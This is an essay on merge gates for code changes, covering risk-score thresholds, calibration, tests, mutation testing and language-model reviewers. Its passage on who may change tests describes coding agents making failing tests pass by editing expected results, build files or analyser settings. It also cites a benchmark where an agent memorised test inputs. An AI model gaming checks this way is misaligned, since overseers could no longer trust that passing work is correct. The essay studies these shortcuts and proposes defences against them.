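If a check costs $200 and an incident costs $50,000, it pays to hold back the riskiest 5% of changes but not the next 5%. If an incident costs $100,000, it pays to hold back both groups. Holding back the next 40% as well pays only if an incident costs more than about $205,000.

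Meta has gated 5%, 10% or 50% of changes. It holds back 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to repair a failure, and 50% during very heavy use, such as around Black Friday. An incident does more damage in both circumstances, so the cost rule also leads to a stricter gate then, although Abreu and colleagues don't derive these levels from costs.

At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues tried nine thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 and chose 0.2 because it gave the highest F1. They say they prefer recall to precision, since the gate only sends changes to a person, but F1 weights the two equally and ignores costs. If their score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.2 with the $200 check would be right for incidents costing $2,000, a figure that seems far too low for an outage during a live football match.

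Incidents also differ in cost, so a change with a lower risk score can be more worth checking. In the invented model from the previous section, the rename had an 11% chance of causing an incident and the edit to the permission check had a 0.9% chance. Suppose a broken rename costs $1,000, because somebody notices and reverts it within minutes, while a broken permission check exposes documents and costs $1 million. Checking the rename then saves $55 on average, which is less than the check costs, while checking the permission edit saves $4,500.

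A company can therefore use one risk score for all its code but set separate thresholds for payments, permissions and internal dashboards. This is easier than building a model for each service, because a service with 5,000 changes a year, 0.1% of which cause incidents, provides only about five incidents a year to learn from. Liu and colleagues say Meta's threshold is adjustable because outage rates differ across products and infrastructure.

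The hardest quantity to estimate is probably *d*. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with 997 of every 1,000 held changes may start to skim, which would lower *d* as the gated share grows. If *d* fell from a half to a quarter, the gate would lose money even with $100,000 incidents. The cost of holding a change can also rise. If each check takes an hour, 1,000 checks fill an eight-hour day for 125 engineers, and any further changes have to wait.

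Each kind of check also needs its own threshold. If an incident costs $50,000, an automated review that costs $2 and finds 10% of faults breaks even on a change with a 0.04% chance of causing one. The average change is riskier than that, so the company could run this review on every change and reserve the $200 check for the few above 0.8%.

### Percentile or probability

A percentile threshold holds back a fixed share of changes, such as the riskiest 10%, so the scores only have to rank changes correctly. A probability threshold holds back every change whose chance of causing an incident exceeds a set value, such as the break-even 0.8%, so the scores have to be accurate probabilities.

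The percentile threshold is easier to run, because the share of changes going to reviewers is known in advance. But that share stays the same when the whole stream becomes riskier. The table assumes that the score still places 60% of the harmful changes in the riskiest 10%:

| A day's changes | Held | Released | Harmful changes released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 10 harmful | 1,000 | 9,000 | 4 |
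| 10,000, of which 20 harmful | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8 |
| 20,000, of which 20 harmful | 2,000 | 18,000 | 8 |

When the base rate of harmful changes doubles, the review queue stays the same length, so the company may not notice until incidents occur. Doubling the volume of changes also doubles the number of harmful changes released, even though the average change is no riskier than before.

When changes become riskier, a probability threshold holds back more of them, provided that the scores rise with the risk. But if the number of changes doubles and their risk stays the same, twice as many fall below 0.8% and get through. To limit the number of incidents, a company could add up the probabilities of all the changes it releases in a day, which gives the expected number of incidents, and lower the threshold whenever the total exceeds a budget. Adams and colleagues describe a blunter limit at Meta,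 a daily cap on how many changes each type of automated task may merge.

With a percentile threshold, whether a change is held also depends on what else people submit. Suppose an AI system adds 10,000 harmless comment edits to the day's 10,000 ordinary changes. A gate that holds the riskiest 10% now holds 2,000 ordinary changes instead of 1,000. A gate that releases the safest half releases the comment edits and holds almost everything else. A team using percentiles should therefore decide which changes to rank together and over what period.

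Loosening a threshold requires evidence about the additional changes it lets through. Meta moved a threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable. However, they give incident and revert rates only for all the changes the system reviewed, as a group. The rates for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk would show how much risk the looser threshold added.

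### Testing whether the probabilities are right

A score is calibrated if about 1% of the changes given a 1% risk cause incidents, and likewise for other values. Halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged, but a change with a real risk of 1% would then be rated 0.5%, below the 0.8% break-even.

Some miscalibration is predictable, such as the inflated scores that come from Meta's resampled training data. If a model is calibrated for its training data, a company can correct its scores for the real base rate using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

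real odds = score odds × (real base odds / training base odds)

A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. Harmful changes make up one in six of the training examples but 0.23% of changes in practice, so the correction reduces these odds to about 0.012, a probability of roughly 1.1%. The 0.8% break-even probability corresponds to a raw score of about 0.41.

A company has to test whether the corrected scores are right. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) describes the usual method. The tester sorts past predictions into bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of changes that turned out to be faulty. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two values, weighted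 by the number of changes in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, recorded as 1 if the change was faulty and 0 if it wasn't.

Shahini and colleagues tested three published defect predictors on changes to two open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. DeepJIT is a neural network that reads the change and its message, CodeBERT4JIT uses an older language model, and LApredict is a logistic regression that relies mainly on the number of lines added. The researchers also tried two ways of correcting a trained model's output:

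| Expected calibration error, OpenStack / Qt | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT | 35% / 33% | 2% / 2% | 36% / 34% |
| CodeBERT4JIT | 12% / 8% | 4% / 2% | 6% / 4% |
| LApredict | 9% / 3% | 8% / 3% | 9% / 2% |

Platt scaling takes the model's raw output *q*, before its conversion to a probability, and fits two numbers, α and β, on data kept out of training:

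p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αq + β)))

Temperature scaling fits only α and leaves β at zero. It can move predictions towards or away from 50%, but it can't lower them all together. DeepJIT's predicted risks were too high across most of their range, which probably explains why temperature scaling helped so little.

Few changes have a 50% chance of causing an incident, and the cost rule gives thresholds far below 50%. Platt scaling pushed nearly all the predictions below 50%, which is hardly a drawback for a production gate. Shahini and colleagues are cautious about the method for this reason, because a gate with a 50% threshold would flag almost nothing. Even without correction, though, LApredict caught only 2.4% of the faulty Qt changes at that threshold.

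These tests used data in which 8% to 13% of changes were faulty, and the same measures can mislead when incidents are much rarer. Even an expected calibration error of 2% is larger than the break-even probability of 0.8%. In the running example, a useless model that gives every change a probability of 0.1% would have no calibration error.

The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. With 15 bins of equal width, the lowest covers 0% to 6.7%, so it can't separate a risk of 0.4% from one of 0.8%. Bins with equal numbers of changes reduce this problem and keep a few stray predictions from dominating the result. On Qt, LApredict's maximum error was 99% with equal-width bins and 8% with equal-count bins.

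The most useful test for a gate is therefore to count incidents among changes scored close to the threshold. This takes a lot of data, because incident counts vary widely by chance. A group of 1,000 changes with a true risk of 0.8% would produce 8 incidents on average, but anything from 3 to 14 would be unsurprising.

### When the score goes out of date

A threshold that was right when the company set it can become wrong as the software and its developers change. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes to Qt and OpenStack and found that the risk models' ranking and calibration worsened considerably within a year of training. The importance of properties such as a change's size and its author's experience also fluctuated. They recommend retraining on data from the last three months.

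This advice is hard to follow when incidents are rare. Three months of data may contain few of them, and because labels arrive late, the newest data is also the least reliable. If the base rate has shifted but the model still ranks changes well, refitting Platt scaling's two parameters may be enough, and this needs much less data than training a new model. If the ranking has worsened, only retraining will help.

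Projects also drift differently. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) measured, over three-month periods, how often one faulty change directly followed another. The rate stayed fairly flat at Mozilla but fluctuated in some other projects. A retraining schedule that suits one service may therefore be too slow for another, and company-wide averages can hide the difference.

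A team can get some warning of drift before the labels arrive. Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam (2023), in *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, look for shifts in how a model arrives at its predictions on new, unlabelled changes. They warn that rebalancing the data, as Meta did for training, may make drift harder to detect. A simpler precaution is to watch the distribution of scores from week to week. A sudden shift is a reason to investigate, but a steady distribution doesn't prove that the score still works, because a new kind of fault may leave the distribution unchanged.

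### Outcomes the gate prevents anyone from seeing

A gate can greatly distort its own records. In the running example, the gate holds six harmful changes. Reviewers find the faults in three of them, and the authors repair those faults. The other three changes merge and cause incidents, as do the four harmful changes that the gate released. The records therefore show seven incidents, three of them from held changes.

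An analyst using these records would put the score's recall at 43% (three out of seven) instead of 60%, and the incident rate among held changes at 0.3% instead of 0.6%. Because 0.3% is below even the 0.4% break-even rate, the company might relax a gate that was saving it money. A model trained on the same records would underestimate the risk of such changes by half. The score looks worse as reviewers catch more faults, and if they had caught all six, the held changes would look perfectly safe.

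Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The records cover only defendants released before trial, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. They argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail here, even when the model has all the relevant information. Such corrections commonly give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. If a gate sends every change above the threshold to a reviewer, there are no unchecked changes above it to give extra weight to.

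*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as Y = Z × Y*. For a gate, Y* is 1 if a change would cause an incident when released unchecked, and Z is 1 if the gate releases it unchecked. When the gate holds a change and engineers repair it, Z is 0, so the recorded outcome Y is 0 regardless of Y*.

Recovering the true rates requires two assumptions. The first is that every kind of change has some chance of release, which a fixed threshold violates. The second is that changes with the same recorded properties are equally risky whether or not the gate released them. Overrides can violate this assumption, because engineers who push a held change through may know something about it that isn't in its recorded properties. Abreu and colleagues report that at Meta, managers can let a held change merge during a freeze if they accept the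 reason for it. The outcomes of those changes are weak evidence about the changes that stayed held.

For each held change, the company should keep the original code, its score, the model version and the threshold in force. If the author repairs and resubmits the change, the new score shouldn't overwrite the old one. When the company trains the model, it should treat the outcome of any change repaired after a hold as unknown.

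Faults found in review can fill part of the gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a similar idea in simulations based on screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline. It combined observed outcomes with judgements that experts consistently agreed on. The combination gave the best results except in the method's known failure case. For code, a company might count a held change as harmful if several reviewers independently agree that its fault would have caused an incident. But reviewers can all miss the same fault, and many of the faults they find would never have caused an incident. If they recorded 50 faults among the 1,000 held changes and the company counted them all as incidents, it would estimate the risk at 5% instead of 0.6%.

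A company can also release a few randomly chosen changes from just above the threshold after only the ordinary checks. This costs little because holding and releasing a change cost the same on average at the break-even point. With $50,000 incidents, releasing a change with a 0.9% risk adds $225 in expected losses and saves the $200 check, so the information from each release costs $25 on average. Permission and payment changes should be exempt from random release, since a single failure could cost far more than $50,000. Random release is too expensive for changes well above the threshold, so the company has to rely on what reviewers recorded about them.

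## Tests and code analysers, and what a passing result proves

Holding a change back prevents an incident only if a check then finds the fault. The checks that need the fewest resources are compilers, tests and code analysers, and a persuasive description of the change doesn't affect their results. Pipelines usually run the quickest checks first so that a change with a missing bracket doesn't occupy a test server for an hour.

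### Checks for every change

The build turns source code into a runnable program and fails if the code breaks the language's grammar. A type check confirms that each value is the kind the code needs, such as a number rather than text. In a strictly typed language, these two checks would find any place in the repository that the 900-line rename had missed, but they would not find missed places in code outside the repository.

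Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found that current models write syntactically correct code nearly 100% of the time. Code with the faulty retry rule would also build. If the payment library required an identifier with every request, leaving it out would break the build, but code that generated a new identifier for each retry would still build and charge the customer twice.

The existing tests only show whether a change has altered behaviour that somebody once thought worth testing, and a lot may be untested. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, made about 60,000 small alterations to code in or near 145 past changes to three open-source projects, then ran each project's own tests. Some alterations make no difference to what a program does, so the researchers counted one as a real fault only if a language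 model managed to write a test that detected it. At least 17% of the alterations tested in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas were real faults that the project's own tests missed. These projects' tests probably miss a smaller share of faults overall, because the researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Simple analysers match suspicious patterns, while others trace data through the program, for example from a web form to a database command. An analyser can cover paths that no test runs, but it finds only the faults it has rules for. General rules don't cover requirements specific to one application, such as preventing a suspended member from opening a document or charging a customer only once.

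Veracode, which sells code scanners, has measured how often AI-written code fails its own. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. Each model completes 80 functions from a comment that says what the function should do, with no instruction to write securely. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four types of vulnerability. The July 2026 report gives these average pass rates:

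| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Models' pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code uses an algorithm that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's input runs as code in another user's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's input forges entries in the system's log | 12% |

According to Veracode, models avoid the top two by copying a familiar pattern, but to avoid the other two they must know where data came from and where it will end up. If that is right, analysers that trace data are the most useful ones to include in a merge gate.

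Veracode profits from alarming figures, and its headline average of 56% is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. The four rates in the table average 49%, and Veracode gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones. But this discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the types of vulnerability. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the report, says the tests used raw models without the tools or human review that a company would use with them. The figures also don't show whether people would do better on the same tasks.

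A more basic limit is that the results rely on Veracode's scanner to classify code as secure or vulnerable. Code counts as secure if the scanner can't recognise its flaws, and harmless code counts as vulnerable if the scanner wrongly flags it. The results therefore show how often this scanner flags AI-written code, but not how many flaws remain after a clean scan.

Secret scanners search a change for passwords and access keys. They are good at finding keys with a known format but can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. It's best to run them before the code leaves the engineer's machine, because the repository's history keeps a secret even after someone deletes it from the code, and the company then has to replace the password or key.

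Dependency scanners compare a program's outside libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities. A clean result means the lists contain no vulnerability for those versions. A new malicious package won't be on any list, so Veracode also recommends blocking such packages before they reach the development environment, and sells a product that does this.

### A discount function that passes its own tests

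Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders of $100 or more. The generator misreads this as 10% off the part of the order above $100 and writes:

price = total − 0.10 × (total − 100)

It also writes two tests, which check that a $150 order costs $145 and a $200 order costs $190. Both pass. The code builds, the existing tests don't cover discounts, and no scanner has a rule against it.

| Order total | Price the shop wants | Price the code charges |
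|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | $82 |
| $100 | $90 | $100 |
| $150 | $135 | $145 |
| $200 | $180 | $190 |

If a model misreads a requirement and then takes the expected test results from its own code, the tests it generates repeat the misreading. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error".

Charoosaei and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, code containing a fault they had injected and asked for tests of the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the fault made a function's default call crash, and the generated test passed only if it crashed. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and an ordinary test generator would have discarded these because they failed on the code it was given. Most of the other tests either passed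 on both versions or failed on both.

Tests that enforce a fault also tend to stay in the project. The researchers followed them through each project's later changes, and 83% to 91% still enforced the fault at the end. When somebody corrects the discount, the two generated tests will fail, and an engineer will have to work out whether the correction or the tests are wrong. The rates may differ for larger models and for natural faults, but even a better model can't infer from the code alone that the shop wanted something else.

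A test written from the requirement exposes the misreading, because a $200 order should cost $180 and the code charges $190. Language models can help write such tests if they aren't shown the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs in a Java library and asked for code that would compute the right answers. For four of the five models, this code matched the requirement slightly more often than it matched the library's actual behaviour. For DeepSeek-V3, the best model, it matched the requirement 89% of the time and the library's behaviour 86% of the time.

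The difference is small and comes from a small pilot. The researchers also wrote the requirements themselves after studying the fixes, so those requirements were probably clearer than most. Even a model that hasn't seen the code could misread a requirement such as "10% off orders of $100 or more". *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that people are still needed to write a correct specification.

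### General rules on many inputs

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks one expected result. One such rule is that the discount never raises the price. A tool that tries random order totals will soon try one below $100 and find, for example, that an $80 order costs $82. The AI-written code doesn't exclude small orders, so the formula adds money to them. The requirement test missed this fault because it checked a $200 order.

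But the property doesn't expose the misreading. If the generator adds a condition that leaves small orders alone, the price never rises, but a $200 order still costs $190. Properties are most useful where a simple rule covers many awkward cases. For the retry rule, the property would be that one order produces at most one charge, however many responses get lost. Testing it requires a fake payment processor that records charges, which the one in the original test didn't do.

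Choosing the property requires care. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that properties written by language models are often trivial or wrong. "The function returns a number" is trivial. "A larger order never costs less" is wrong here, though it sounds sensible, because a $99 order costs $99 and a $100 order costs $90.

Models can nevertheless find real bugs this way. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran two such tools on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. A company that wants to block merges when such tests fail would also need to know how many false alarms there are for each real bug.

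### Altering the code to test the tests

Suppose an engineer corrects the discount so that the code multiplies the total by 0.9 if it is at least $100. She tests orders of $50 and $200, and both tests pass. In mutation testing, a tool makes an altered copy of the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it to check whether they detect the change. If the mutant gives the discount only above $100, both tests still pass, so they would miss a fault at exactly $100. She can add a test that a $100 order costs $90. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, was already 100% without this test, so it did not reveal the gap.

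Mutation testing assumes that the original code is right. In the misread version, changing 0.10 to 0.20 creates a mutant that charges the correct $180 for a $200 order. The generated tests fail on this mutant, and mutation testing counts that as a success. A high mutation score therefore shows that the tests detect changes in the code, even if they check for the wrong result.

Mutants can also guide a model in writing tests. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert typical privacy faults into code and then write tests to catch them. The system produced 571 tests that caught faults that existing tests missed. A rule that each new test must cover new lines would have discarded 277 of them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. About half of the 9,095 mutants that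 built and passed the existing tests were useless because they appeared to behave exactly like the original code.

The same technique can search for faults in a change before it merges. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that runs overnight on changes that a risk model has flagged. A language model infers what a change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. For each one, the system makes a mutant of the old code and generates tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. It then runs these tests on the real change. A failure means the change altered some behaviour, and someone has to decide whether that was intended.

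The discount shows why this decision is hard to automate. Tests that an $80 order costs $80 and a $200 order costs $200 both pass on the old code, which had no discounts, and fail on the new code. Only the $80 failure comes from a fault, because the shop wanted a lower price for the $200 order.

Meta asked 41 engineers about such failures. Eight confirmed a fault, and Becker and colleagues judged that four of these faults would have caused serious failures in production. That is about one serious fault for every ten engineers asked. By comparison, fewer than one in 100 of the changes that Meta's best risk score ranked in the riskiest 5% led to an incident. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. These counts don't measure how many faults the tests missed, but they are a good reason to combine the two methods, using the risk score to choose the changes and the generated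 tests to point to specific behaviour.

### Proof

A formal proof shows that a rule holds for every possible input, including those that random testing never tries. Proving that the corrected discount never raises a price takes two cases:

- If total < 100, then price = total.
- If total ≥ 100, then price = 0.9 × total, which is less than total.

For larger programs, engineers write a precise specification and use software to check every step of the proof that the code meets it. The proof covers only what they specified. The misread discount, with its condition for small orders, would still meet a specification that only required discounts never to raise a price. A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the proved code, such as the database returning the right total.

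Writing specifications is slow, so proof makes most sense where an incident would be very expensive, as with payments and permissions. But sometimes proof takes little work. The permission check has only two yes-or-no conditions, so four tests cover every combination and are as good as a proof. The faulty version, with "or" in place of "and", fails two of them.

### Who writes the tests and who may change them

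The person who asked for the discount should decide what a $200 order costs. Before the AI writes the code, that person can write down the expected prices for a few orders, including one on each side of any boundary and one exactly on it. Checking four prices takes far less time than reading the code. The team that maintains the code should then own the tests and decide when an old expected result no longer applies.

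The generator can write additional tests. Once a person has confirmed their expected results, these tests help to detect accidental changes later. Until then, the gate shouldn't treat them as evidence that the code is correct.

Existing tests need protection from the change they are meant to check. When the $200 test fails, the generator can make it pass by correcting the code or by changing the expected price from $180 to $190. It could also edit a build file so the test no longer runs, or an analyser setting so a rule no longer applies. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, test data and expected outputs among the shortcuts coding agents may take. Such an edit may be a single line in a change of several hundred lines.

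Some of these edits are legitimate. If the shop raises the minimum order to $120, the $100 test has to change. A workable rule is to let anyone add tests but require the owner's approval to edit or delete existing tests, build files and analyser settings, preferably in a separate change. The source host can enforce this. The gate should also take its tests and settings from the main version of the code, so an edit can't affect the decision on the change that contains it.

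Hiding some acceptance tests from the generator prevents it from fitting its code to them. These tests check whether the finished work meets the requirement. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate an agent's work. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features, as real users would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The worst gaps grew with program size. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

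Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. That label is too broad, because an agent that isn't gaming the tests can still build features that work separately but fail together. Either way, a generator that has seen the tests can pass them all and still deliver a program that doesn't work, and tests it hasn't seen are more likely to reveal this.

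Hidden tests lose their value if the generator receives detailed reports of each failure and tries again, because it can gradually fit its code to those tests too. A company can limit the detail in these reports and replace some of the tests from time to time. Hidden tests must also check only what the requirement states or clearly implies.

### When a passing change isn't fit to merge

Fair hidden tests are hard to write, as two widely used benchmarks show. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 expert-screened tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and its solution must pass tests that the model hasn't seen.

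In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but there may be more among the tasks it didn't audit.

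OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some of the tests were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. Human reviewers gave this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's automated pipeline found it in 4.1%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but not in finding tests that pass bad solutions.

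In a merge gate, tests that are too strict block good changes, and engineers may learn to override them. Weak tests let faulty changes through without warning, so a company that investigates only failed tests won't find those changes.

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, also reject many changes that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes. Most of these had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

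On this adjusted scale, the share of AI solutions that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions, which matter less to a company that mainly wants to prevent incidents. Other rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults.

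The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may since have narrowed. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a first review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable changes. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes, which shows how much approval depends on who reviews the code.

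## Using a language model as a reviewer

The maintainers in METR's study found faults by reading code that had already passed its tests. A model reviewer reads code in a similar way, and is fast enough to cover every change. It can point out problems that no test or analyser rule covers, but it also misses faults and reports some that don't exist.

### How a model reviewer works

The simplest reviewer is a model that receives only the edited lines. Given the fifteen lines of the faulty retry rule, it may flag that a retry could charge the customer twice. But it can't confirm this, because the edit doesn't show whether the payment library automatically attaches the same identifier to both requests.

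A model with access to the whole repository can open the payment library and check. If it can also run code, it can write a test in which a fake processor records the first charge and then loses the response. If the retry produces a second charge, the model has demonstrated the fault.

The reviewer also needs the original request. In the discount example, nothing in the code shows that the shop wanted 10% off the whole order, and the generator's description of the change probably repeats its misreading of the request.

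Extra context doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on changes to open-source projects. When the models were given little more than the edit, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included extracts from related code and tests. This is weak evidence against giving models access to the repository, because even the longest prompts held only about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the models couldn't choose what to look up.

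A reviewer needs some context that isn't in the code, such as which outside programs still use the old name after the 900-line rename. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes how teams can record such facts for the reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One rule is to preserve certain message names because another program listens for them. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer reported 98% of the rule violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for a control version. Broad rules easily produced needless comments, so Srikanth recommends testing new rules on a change that should trigger a comment, a similar but safe change, and an unrelated one.

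The reviewer returns a list of findings, and UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides, recommends giving each one a location, a description of the failure, a severity and a required action. For the retry rule, the finding would list the lines that resend the request, describe how a lost response leads to a second charge, and block the merge until both requests carry the same identifier. The reviewer can read the repository but not edit it. The system saves a copy of the change in each round so people can later tell which version the findings refer to.

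Some products divide this work among several agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes agents that search for bugs in parallel, try to verify them to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. By the earlier cost rule for thresholds, a $20 review that found half of all faults would break even on a change with a 0.08% chance of causing a $50,000 incident. The average risk in the earlier example was 0.1%, so reviewing every change could pay for itself. However, this calculation leaves out the time engineers spend on the comments, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of incident-causing faults its reviewer finds.

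### Commenting, blocking and releasing

A company can use the same reviewer to comment on changes, block them or release them, and a mistake has different consequences in each role. A wrong comment wastes a few minutes. A wrong block delays a good change, so a reviewer that blocks needs high precision. A wrong release puts a fault into production, so a reviewer that releases changes without human approval needs high recall. A model that is nearly always right when it reports a fault but misses a third of all faults could be useful for blocking changes but dangerous for approving them.

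Anthropic leaves approval to people. Srikanth describes Codex as an additional reviewer, with tests and required approvals still controlling what can merge. Meta, by contrast, merges some low-risk changes after automated review alone. Text inside a change can influence a model reviewer, so a model's approval alone should not be enough to merge changes to payments, permissions or other sensitive code.

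### What a comment is worth

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of its reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. They accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because engineers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They propose that a reviewer should choose the findings that maximise this value:

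value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

All the costs can be measured in minutes of an engineer's time. Suppose a comment about a serious fault has an 80% chance of being right and would save 60 minutes. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10. A style remark takes just as long to check but saves only 2 minutes, even though it is 90% likely to be right:

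- Serious fault: 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes
- Style remark: 0.9 × 2 − 5 − 0.1 × 10 = −4.2 minutes

Even a style remark that was certain to be right would mean a net loss of 3 minutes. The comment about the serious fault would be worth making at any confidence above 21%, so by this formula, with these numbers, serious faults are worth reporting on fairly weak evidence. Higher precision is justified only if a false alarm loses more than 10 minutes, perhaps because engineers then read later comments less carefully. If each false alarm lost 60 minutes, the break-even confidence would rise to 54%.

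The OpenAI reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code, though they acknowledge that the two groups of changes may differ.

An author may act on a wrong comment because complying is quicker than arguing, especially if Codex makes the edit. An author may also ignore a correct comment because the fault seems minor. The gap between 46% and 53% could therefore come from less accurate comments, different changes or different authors. The percentages also don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

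Another OpenAI test did measure recall, using problems that people had already found in the company's code. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code when it had less computing time. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex-written code, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes needed a later bug fix, but it gives no figures.

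Anthropic's newer figures have similar limits. After the company introduced its reviewer, the share of its own code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That 1% excludes wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking, so the true error rate could be much higher.

### Rejecting correct code

False alarms matter more when the reviewer's verdict can block a merge. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how often models reject correct code. They used more than 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks, with one correct and one faulty solution per task. Five models judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running any tests. Jin and Chen asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix for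 any rejected code.

The results for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, show how much the wording of the request can matter:

| Correct MBPP solutions that the model rejected | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
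| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct code when it had to give an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict. For GPT-4o, the longest prompt added 267 wrong rejections on MBPP and prevented at most 19 wrong acceptances. Half the solutions in this test were faulty. Most changes in a company's merge queue are sound, so the longest prompt would add far more wrong rejections there for each wrong acceptance it prevented.

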